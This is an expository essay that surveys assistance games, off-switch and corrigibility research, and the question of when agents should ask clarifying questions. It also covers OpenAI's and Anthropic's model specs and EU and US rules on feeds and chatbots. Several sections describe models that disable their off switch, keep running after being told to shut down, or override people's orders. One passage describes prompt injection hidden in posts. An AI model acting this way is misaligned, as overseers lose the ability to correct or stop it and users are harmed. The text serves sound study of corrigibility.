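In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person acts as if nobody were watching, but in an assistance game she can gain by teaching the robot what she wants. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two paper clips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paper clip is worth 0.52 points to her and a staple 0.48. If she weren't trying to teach the robot, she would make two paper clips, for 1.04 points. A robot that saw this would probably make 90 paper clips, worth 46.8 points. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 points but shows the robot that she values the two almost equally. The robot can then make 50 of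 each, worth 50 points to her.

Asking questions is useful to the machine for the same reason. It earns more reward by finding out what she wants, so nobody has to program it to be curious or polite.

### Why a machine would leave its off switch alone

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the goal can remove that reason. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person stop it.

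Suppose a booking agent has found a non-refundable ticket that is worth 10 points if it suits the traveller and −60 if it doesn't.

| What the agent does | Value if it is 71% sure | Value if it is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Buys at once | −10.3 | 6.5 |
| Gives up | 0 | 0 |
| Shows her the plan and lets her stop it | 7.1 | 9.5 |

Showing her the plan is best in both columns because she lets the purchase through only when it is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person decides rationally, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

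The proof depends on the traveller deciding well. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. Suppose the traveller makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. An agent that is 95% sure should still show her the plan, which is now worth 8.25 points. But an agent that is 99% sure does better by bypassing her, because buying at once is worth 9.3 points and showing her the plan is worth only 8.85.

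If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, the paper gives an exact rule:

advantage of waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of correction

Here μ is the robot's average estimate and σ² measures its uncertainty. Responsiveness is how much more likely she is to approve as the action becomes better for her. The chance of correction is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. A robot that is very sure, or that expects her to decide almost at random, has little reason to wait.

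In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't fix this by making every robot extremely unsure. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, and an underconfident one gets little done. The model also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could read the person's emails, it might do better to disable the switch, read them and then decide for itself.

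### The arithmetic of asking

A question can be more useful than a veto, because the agent may learn from the answer which ticket to buy instead. For example, the traveller's choice of a direct flight left a program 71% sure that time matters most to her. The right ticket is again worth 10 points and the wrong one −60, and asking her subtracts 1 point for her time and patience.

value of buying now = 0.71 × 10 − 0.29 × 60 = −10.3

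value of asking first = 10 − 1 = 9

The agent should ask. In general, it should act without asking only if

chance of being wrong < cost of asking / (gain if right + loss if wrong)

For the ticket, this is 1/70, so the agent needs to be about 98.6% sure. The bar is much lower when mistakes are cheap.

| Decision | Value if right | Value if wrong | Confidence needed to skip the question |
|---|---|---|---|
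| Non-refundable ticket | 10 | −60 | 98.6% |
| Ticket she can cancel for a small fee | 10 | −5 | 93.3% |
| Next song on a playlist | 1 | −1 | 50% |

An agent should therefore confirm purchases it can't reverse but play the next song without asking. Under the earlier assumptions, with β = 1, the traveller would have to choose the direct flight five times before the agent could buy the non-refundable ticket without asking. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Claude predicted people's choices between gambles correctly far less often than an agent would need to before buying that ticket unasked.

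These calculations also assume the traveller is neutral about risk. If she minds a loss twice as much as a risk-neutral person would, the agent needs to be 99.2% sure before acting without asking. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a proxy agent, which copies its user's attitude to risk, from an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer sets or limits. A proxy would ask a cautious traveller more often than a bolder one, while a tool might use the same threshold for both.

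The agent also has to choose a good question. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) scores each question by information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the model's uncertainty. This score suits a guessing game, where the only aim is to find the answer, but it can mislead a booking agent. If the agent has no idea whether she prefers a window or an aisle seat, asking would gain 1 bit of information, compared with 0.87 bits for the question about price and time. But if she loses only 1 point for the wrong seat, guessing loses her half a point on average, which is less than she would lose by being asked.

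*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) instead treats a conversation as an assistance game, in which a question matters only if the answer could improve what the assistant does. The assistant writes the user's possible intents in ordinary language and uses a model of how users talk to interpret their replies. In their tests, the researchers made this model differ from the simulated user, which is fairer than giving the assistant a perfect model, since no real assistant will have one.

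### Confident and wrong

The rule for when to ask uses the agent's confidence, which can be too high. Suppose the agent assumes travellers choose very reliably (β = 3). After seeing a traveller choose three direct flights, it is 99.7% sure that time matters most, so it buys without asking. If β = 1 is closer to the truth, the same three choices justify only about 94% confidence. Buying is then worth 5.7 points, while asking would have been worth 9.

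The agent's list of possible goals may also omit the true one, as with the user who avoids an airport where she once lost a suitcase. If that airport is Frankfurt and the cheaper flights all connect there, a program that considers only price and time assigns a higher probability to her being in a hurry each time she books a direct flight. On a route with no direct flight, it books the quickest connection, through Frankfurt, without asking her. Even if it had asked whether price or time matters more, neither answer would have revealed that she avoids Frankfurt.

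*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in a model where a robot decides whether to follow a person's orders. When the robot didn't account for features that the person cared about, it obeyed less than it should have. Extra, irrelevant features made it obey more. An engineer who isn't sure whether travellers care which airport they use should therefore include airports as a feature.

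The same paper suggests treating repeated refusals of first orders as a warning sign. A robot that infers goals only from the orders it has received, with no prior beliefs, should follow nearly every first order. If it keeps calculating that it should refuse them, it is probably missing something and should go back to obeying.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much harm an undetected error can do. In his example, a system has a 90% chance of having the right reward formula and a 10% chance of having a plus sign where there should be a minus. There is also a 50% chance that the person's true preference makes the risky action disastrous. In the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and the action is disastrous, the system takes the action whatever she orders, and she loses 50 points. That is an average loss of 2.5 points across all cases, more than the 2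 points that the best outcome would bring. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it. The system is uncertain about what she wants but certain about the formula, so nothing she says can correct the sign.

Engineers could program the machine to stop when told, whatever it has inferred. In Carey's example, this lets the person earn 0.9 points on average. But if the machine can avoid situations where she can stop it, the original problem returns.

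*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes this idea further by separating deference from the task. (A "corrigible" system lets people correct it or switch it off.) The proposed agent has five objectives in a strict order of priority. Deference and keeping the off switch available rank above the task reward, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. The paper proves a limit on how often the agent would violate a safety property if training gets each objective slightly wrong. This is a better answer to Carey than uncertainty alone, but the proof does not cover larger errors, such as a reversed sign in the deference objective.

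### Does deference fade as the machine learns?

In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. This benefited the person if the robot's model was right. In the long run, a person who gives poor orders has the most to gain from a robot that sometimes overrides those orders.

A machine that has finished learning but is wrong would behave the same way, and it could not tell that it was wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people sometimes choose badly, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is still uncertain. The paper concludes that developers should not build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

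*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) finds that deference can fail even earlier. In the original game, the robot makes only one decision. Suppose instead that it makes 100, each between two actions worth −1 and +1 to the person. It proposes the −1 action, and she tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but it stays on because it has 99 rounds left in which to discover the good one.

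Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting her say "wait" as well as "shut down". They also point out that the disobedient robots in their examples mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to do what she has just rejected. They argue that this behavior may be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that an assistant that asks only when it has real doubts would be more useful than one that always asks. Their approach is reasonable for an agent whose confidence is accurate, but it gives no protection against Carey's faulty system.

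Machines may also have information that people don't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine an assistant with code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant observes which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Her computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
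|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", the user should say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, and the pair averages 1 point. They average 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So a well-designed assistant may skip the question even when the user is perfectly rational.

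Part of the problem is that the assistant's question leaves out which version the code was for. If the assistant told her, she would approve only the matching pairs, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can safely leave the decision to a rational person if it can tell them everything it has observed. However, telling them only part of it can make the machine defer less often than if it had said nothing. A booking agent that asks "Buy this ticket for €92?" should therefore also mention the fourteen-hour layover in Frankfurt.

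### When people answer badly or stop reading

The calculations so far assume that the traveller's answer is right. If she misreads the question 5% of the time and the agent does what she says, asking is worth 5.5 points instead of 9. This is still far better than buying on a guess that is 71% likely to be right. Long plans are harder to judge, so her error rate would probably rise if the agent asked her to approve a two-week itinerary all at once. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking about small, simple steps, but then the agent has to ask many more questions. They describe a household robot that asks before picking up each mug, and its owner would soon stop using it.

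People also stop reading the questions when a system asks too many. *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms* (Serramia, Criado and Luck, 2023) reports that constant questions annoy users and lead them to accept whatever the system suggests. It cites a study of cookie banners, the notices that ask for permission to track visitors to a website. People ignored the banners 70% of the time and clicked on them for privacy reasons only 10% of the time.

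Suppose the agent asks the traveller to approve the direct flight, and she taps "yes" without reading 30% of the time. The value of asking falls from 9 points to 2.9. If she does this more than about 44% of the time, the agent would serve her better by not buying the ticket. Worse, an agent that treats each tap as a considered answer becomes more confident in its guess. Each question also uses up some of the attention she would have given to the next one, so an agent that asks about seats may get a careless answer about the fare.

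Serramia and colleagues propose predicting a user's answer from the known preferences of similar users. The system would adopt a rule only when the prediction was strong and well supported, and would still ask about sensitive matters, such as sharing the user's contacts. The researchers had not tested the proposal. It would mean fewer questions, but people with unusual preferences would be the most likely to get a rule that doesn't suit them.

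### What current assistants do

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF discourages chatbots from asking clarifying questions, because it rewards a single highly rated reply and a question delays the answer. The test assistant that recorded the cheapest flight to Los Angeles without asking about airlines fits this account, though one case doesn't show how often assistants guess.

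*ToolTurns* (2026) tests assistants on requests such as "What games are happening this weekend?", which leaves out the sport and the place. A simulated user supplies the missing details if the assistant asks, then makes two further requests. Every model succeeded less often on the follow-ups than on the first request. The models that completed the most tasks did not always have the best-rated conversations, so a developer who trains for pleasant dialogue may not get a model that completes more tasks.

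Better evidence that uncertainty helps comes from Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. In 2018, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, exponentially reduced the computation required. Even so, Laidlaw and colleagues report that work before theirs handled fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant Laidlaw and colleagues developed helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

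A standard learning method failed at this. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing, much like the underconfident robot in the off-switch game. AssistanceZero, the new method, separates prediction from the choice of action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to compare possible moves. With a simulated player, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard method, and cut the player's own actions from 200 to 158.

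The researchers then tested their assistant with real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper scored 1.7, and an expert human helper scored 4.0. Players especially liked how the researchers' assistant responded to correction. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

This is the best demonstration so far that the approach can work with a huge number of goals, but mistakes in the game did little harm. A misplaced block lost one point and anyone could remove it, so the assistant could learn by trial and error. The players also had the plan in front of them, and few travellers could describe the holiday they want in that much detail. The assistant never asked anything in words, because it could only move, place a block, break one or wait.

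Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would then benefit from asking questions but not from fooling the user. The result would depend on how well the simulated user resembles real ones. AssistanceZero's model of its players drew on 18 recorded sessions with five people, which may be enough for building houses but not for everything people ask of a chatbot. Newer theoretical work still relies on people behaving sensibly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) excludes certain blunders from its analysis, such as placing a block far from all the others, because its model of people makes them extremely unlikely.

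### Feedback after the consequences

An agent that is sure of its guess won't ask, but the traveller can still tell it afterwards that it was wrong. Hindsight feedback means judging an action once its consequences are known. The traveller might give a thumbs-up to a message announcing a €92 ticket to Lisbon on the day of booking, then complain after the night in Frankfurt. The complaint is better evidence of what the traveller wanted.

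Developers can't wait months for every rating. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues have proposed showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge a chatbot's advice. If the simulation is realistic, this should reduce the reward for advice that sounds good but turns out badly. Real outcomes can also mislead raters. A strike may make a sensible booking look like a mistake, and someone whose tastes the system has changed may be content with a result she would once have refused.

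A single complaint can be enough to make the overconfident agent ask. Based on three direct flights, it was 99.7% sure that time mattered most to the user. Suppose a complaint about the fare is 20 times more likely from someone who cares mostly about price. The agent's confidence then falls to about 95%, below the threshold for buying a non-refundable ticket, so it asks before the next purchase. The complaint comes too late to save the first ticket, so the agent still needs to ask before taking an irreversible step. If the user complains about Frankfurt, an agent that considers only price and time has no way to record what she meant.

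## What limits do developers, users and the law set?

The company that runs a booking agent, not the traveller, decides how sure the agent must be before it buys and whether her complaint about Frankfurt counts for more than an airline's commission. Some companies have published rules for such decisions, users can change a few settings, and lawmakers in the EU and some American states have begun to restrict what companies may do.

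### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave and gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule during a conversation, and a user can set aside a user-level rule only by saying so. Hints, such as the user's history, can also override guidelines, which are the lowest level. A model may therefore infer from past chats that a user likes short answers, but it may not infer that the user would rather not hear the truth.

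*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. The first is faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) ("ChatGPT now has its own manual of ethics and values") gives the example of a user who asks for help comparing job offers. The model may apply a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it tells her so and lets her correct it. Under this rule, the Lisbon agent should have said that it was putting price ahead of arrival time. OpenAI also wants agents to respect spending limits, but a limit would not have helped here because the bad ticket was the cheap one.

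According to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new text also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that he may regret it, but must not treat that prediction as his decision. This largely accepts the objection that it is paternalistic for an assistant to overrule people based on what it thinks they truly want.

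Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* ("OpenAI wants ChatGPT to understand your intentions") describes a user who has told ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate cake, the model asks whether he wants to make an exception, and orders it if he says yes. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it doesn't ask. Under the same rule, Tom, who asked for help to stop gambling, would get a reminder but could not lock himself out until September. Thezvi thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making the lock hard to undo, which seems right for gambling.

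Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word meaning "happy" probably wants several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument rewritten. Claude should also consider the person's deeper goals, unstated standards and long-term well-being, and respect their right to make their own decisions. In Tom's case, the two documents would probably lead to similar answers, but OpenAI's sets clearer priorities and Anthropic's gives the model more room to weigh his circumstances.

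Anthropic and OpenAI set similar limits on flattery. Anthropic tells Claude not to be sycophantic. OpenAI lets users explicitly request a one-sided answer but, as Infobae reports, its model should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear. For example, a user who once called herself a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision. Thumbs-up ratings tend to reward the behaviour this rule forbids, so OpenAI has to train against part of its user feedback.

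OpenAI and Anthropic treat dependence on their models differently. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records that in October 2025 the company added a root-level section against language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the model. A firm that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models is not supposed to be able to switch off a root-level section. Anthropic's test is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse the reliance. Someone who asks for working code may be happy not to learn how to write it, but Claude should show a lonely user that having other support matters too. This test suits individuals better than a blanket rule, but the model has to guess what a person would want on reflection, often from a single conversation.

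Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, because time with the friend is worth having. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to optimising for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" is reasonable, since a long session may have been useful, but it leaves OpenAI to decide which sessions are beneficial. Kleinberg's model of the two selves showed that a company can't tell from the length of a visit whether it benefited the user. The commitment also concerns OpenAI's intentions, but a system can learn to hold people's attention without anyone intending it.

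### Who checks whether a model complies

Companies do most of the testing themselves. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each reply on a scale of 1 to 7 five times. A reply passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
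| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The highest-scoring model was also the grader. People had checked the grading instructions against sample replies, so gross favouritism is unlikely, but a grader may still miss the same problems as the model it grades. GPT-4o's low score partly reflects rules that OpenAI wrote after training it. The later models did no better than GPT-5 Thinking, so compliance does not rise with every release.

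The test is also limited, as Guo and Wolfe acknowledge. It has between two and three conversations per clause, all of them everyday requests without tricks. If a model broke a rule one time in ten, three conversations would miss the problem 73% of the time. Dependence is even harder to test this way, because it develops over weeks and each reply may look harmless on its own.

*SpecEval* (2025), an outside evaluation, also used language models as judges. It tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about how they should behave, and found consistency gaps of up to 20 percent. In one case, GPT-4.1 broke a rule about being "rationally optimistic" by making guarantees it couldn't keep.

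Neither test covers the October 2026 rules, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not fully reflect them. On the day it published the rules, OpenAI also changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to cut overly flattering language. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the change reached people on the Free and Go plans and those who hadn't signed in, but did not affect the main model on the Plus and Pro plans. That model may have needed the correction less, but outsiders can't tell because the notes include no measurements. OpenAI was still reducing flattery in released models more than a year after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update.

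Critics can use these documents to point out broken promises, but no outside body enforces the documents themselves, and the company can rewrite them at any time.

### Settings that few people use

Most services let users correct some of the inferences made about them. ChatGPT users can read and delete saved memories or turn memory off, and Instagram and TikTok let people reset their recommendations. Feeds also offer "not interested" buttons, lists of topics, and sometimes the option to see posts in chronological order.

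The literature that Kim and colleagues review suggests that so few people use these controls partly because they struggle to work them and to predict what they will do to the feed. A simple control can attract more use when people care about the result. When the film site MovieLens let users switch between recommendation algorithms, about a quarter did so, according to a 2015 study by Michael Ekstrand and others. Most of those who switched tried a few algorithms and then settled on one.

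Pressing a button to reject unwanted recommendations doesn't guarantee much either. *Does This Button Work?* (2022), a Mozilla study by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky, used data from 22,722 YouTube users to measure how many unwanted recommendations each control prevented.

| Control on YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
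| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The figures are from 2022, and YouTube may have improved since. At the time, the button whose label best described what a user wanted had the least effect, which might lead her to give up. X's heavy penalty for a predicted "not interested" doesn't guarantee that the topic will go away either.

A reset deletes the old record but leaves the rule that produced it. If the reader whose feed filled up with gardening reset it, the same rule would exaggerate whichever topic she happened to click on first. A reset is more useful to people whose lives have changed, such as a couple who have stopped looking for a flat.

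A chronological feed avoids inferring what users want, but Lazar and colleagues point out that it leaves users to do all the sorting and lets recent posts crowd out better ones from people in other time zones. In the large 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, people whom researchers moved to a chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. So a feed without profiling is not automatically better, and a company that makes one easy to find can expect its users to spend less time on its apps.

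### An agent that filters for the user

Lazar and colleagues propose that a language-model agent, rather than the platform, choose what a person reads. She would tell the agent in ordinary words what she wants, and it would fetch posts and articles from many sites and rank them for her. The agent would need a description of her preferences that she can read and correct, a record of what it has already shown her, a way to find candidates, and a model to choose among them.

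The agent could judge a post by reading it, so it would not need a log of every pause and click. It could collect research papers from several archives, or keep up with a user's friends across four networks, which would make it easier for the user to leave any one network. Earlier plans for independent ranking services have mostly stalled because platforms, citing competition and privacy law, will not share their behavioural data. An agent that reads the posts needs less of that data.

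Whether it needs few enough resources depends on how widely it searches. Suppose each post is 200 tokens long. At $1 per million tokens, the input price that Releasebot lists for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, reading 1,000 posts a day would cost 20 cents a day, or $73 a year. Reading 10,000 a day would cost $730 a year. A cheap filter could discard most posts first, but it would then make most of the decisions.

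Lazar and colleagues list four unsolved problems: computing cost, finding candidates without a central store of data, modelling preferences reliably, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page. For example, a post might contain an invisible instruction to rank it first. If the agent can also reply or buy things, a hidden instruction could do more damage than a bad recommendation.

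They think none of these problems looks prohibitive. The hardest may be getting the user's preferences right, because a written description of them has all the weaknesses of stated preferences. People who asked Twitter for more of what they wanted got less from the other political side, and an agent could apply such preferences to everything they read. The description would also reveal a lot about the user if it leaked. Lazar and colleagues warn that if the existing platforms build them, the same incentives will probably shape the agents.

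### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. It has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. The ban on manipulation covers a system only if all of these hold:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- it materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
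- they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

A chatbot that lied to a gambler about his odds so that he would keep betting could well meet all four conditions. The news app that got its reader hooked on football rumours would not, because the only harm to her was a few dull evenings.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, found another gap when the law was still a draft. The draft mentioned distorting behaviour but not distorting preferences, and the final text is the same. A system could change what someone wants months before any harmful act. By then she would be choosing freely by her new standards, and a regulator would struggle to identify an impaired decision. Franklin et al. proposed also banning systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences.

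Defenders of the current wording can argue that a changed preference matters in law only once it has consequences, and that the ban covers harmful effects whether or not anyone intended them. That would be persuasive if investigators could trace a decision back to a feed from the previous year, but they would need to know what the person wanted before seeing it, and platforms seldom ask. The proposed wording would have to keep the conditions about manipulation and harm so that it doesn't ban good tutoring, which changes preferences on purpose.

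"Purposefully" is also hard to apply to software. Franklin and colleagues adopt a test based only on conduct. Under this test, a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will cause the outcome, and benefits from it. The news app might meet these conditions for changing its reader's tastes, but an investigator would need to see its training records to know. Technical penalties on preference shift would require much the same evidence.

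By early 2026, no regulator had announced a fine under the manipulation ban. The lack of fines is weak evidence that manipulation is rare, because the law was new and many national authorities were still being set up.

### The right to a feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates feeds more directly. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why, and to describe any options for changing them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling.

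Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act would let a user discover that replies affect her feed, but it doesn't require a platform to publish that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. Article 38 protects people who find the feed that isn't based on profiling and stay in it, but it doesn't limit how a company interprets everyone else's behaviour. Both articles were written for feeds and search results, so they fit a chatbot's memory poorly.

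The Amsterdam District Court applied these duties to Meta in October 2025. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, had complained that Facebook and Instagram hid the non-profiled feed and returned people to the profiled one when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feed easy to reach and to remember each user's choice, or pay €100,000 a day up to a maximum of €5 million. Meta said it would appeal, arguing that the European Commission should decide such questions. The court recognised that the right to choose a feed is worth little if the choice lapses each time the app closes, but the maximum penalty is small for a company of Meta's size.

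The Commission went further against TikTok in February 2026, when it reached the preliminary view that the app's endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the Act because TikTok had not properly assessed how they might harm users. TikTok rejected the finding, which is not a penalty. Unlike a right to opt out, the finding treats the design of the feed as the risk.

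### American state laws

New York and California have restricted feeds for children and set rules for companion chatbots.

| Law | What it would stop | What it would miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act (2024) | Feeds ranked using a child's data without a parent's consent | Adults' feeds | Takes effect 180 days after final rules, which the attorney general proposed in September 2025 |
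| California, SB 976 (2024) | Similar feeds for children | Adults' feeds | A federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025 while a challenge continued |
| New York, AI companion law | Companions with no plan for users who mention suicide, or that fail to remind people they are not human | Flattery and training for engagement | In force since November 2025; the attorney general can seek penalties |
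| California, SB 243 | Similar failures, with reminders to children to take a break every three hours | Flattery and training for engagement | In force since January 2026; people harmed by a breach can sue |

The two feed laws are unusual because they restrict inference itself. Broadly, a service may show a child posts from accounts she has chosen to follow, but needs a parent's consent to rank posts by what she lingered on. The laws therefore favour stated preferences over revealed ones, which makes sense for people with little practice at resisting temptation. But a shy teenager who would never follow an account about depression may not come across one that helps.

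The chatbot laws require a companion chatbot to remind users after three hours that it is an AI, but they don't remove the incentive to flatter them. Cheng's experiments suggest that the reminder may have little effect, since people who knew that advice came from an AI system were no less influenced by it. An earlier version of California's bill would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

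### Who can see the evidence

All these limits depend on information held by the company that infers what users want. That company usually earns more from advertising or subscriptions when users stay longer, and it also keeps the records that would show whether staying was good for them.

Regulators have begun to demand some of this information. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data from the largest platforms to study serious risks in the EU.

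The last of these powers could matter most because it could let a researcher compare what a feed showed people under different rankings. The logs would still record only what people did, so the researcher would also have to survey the same people before and after.
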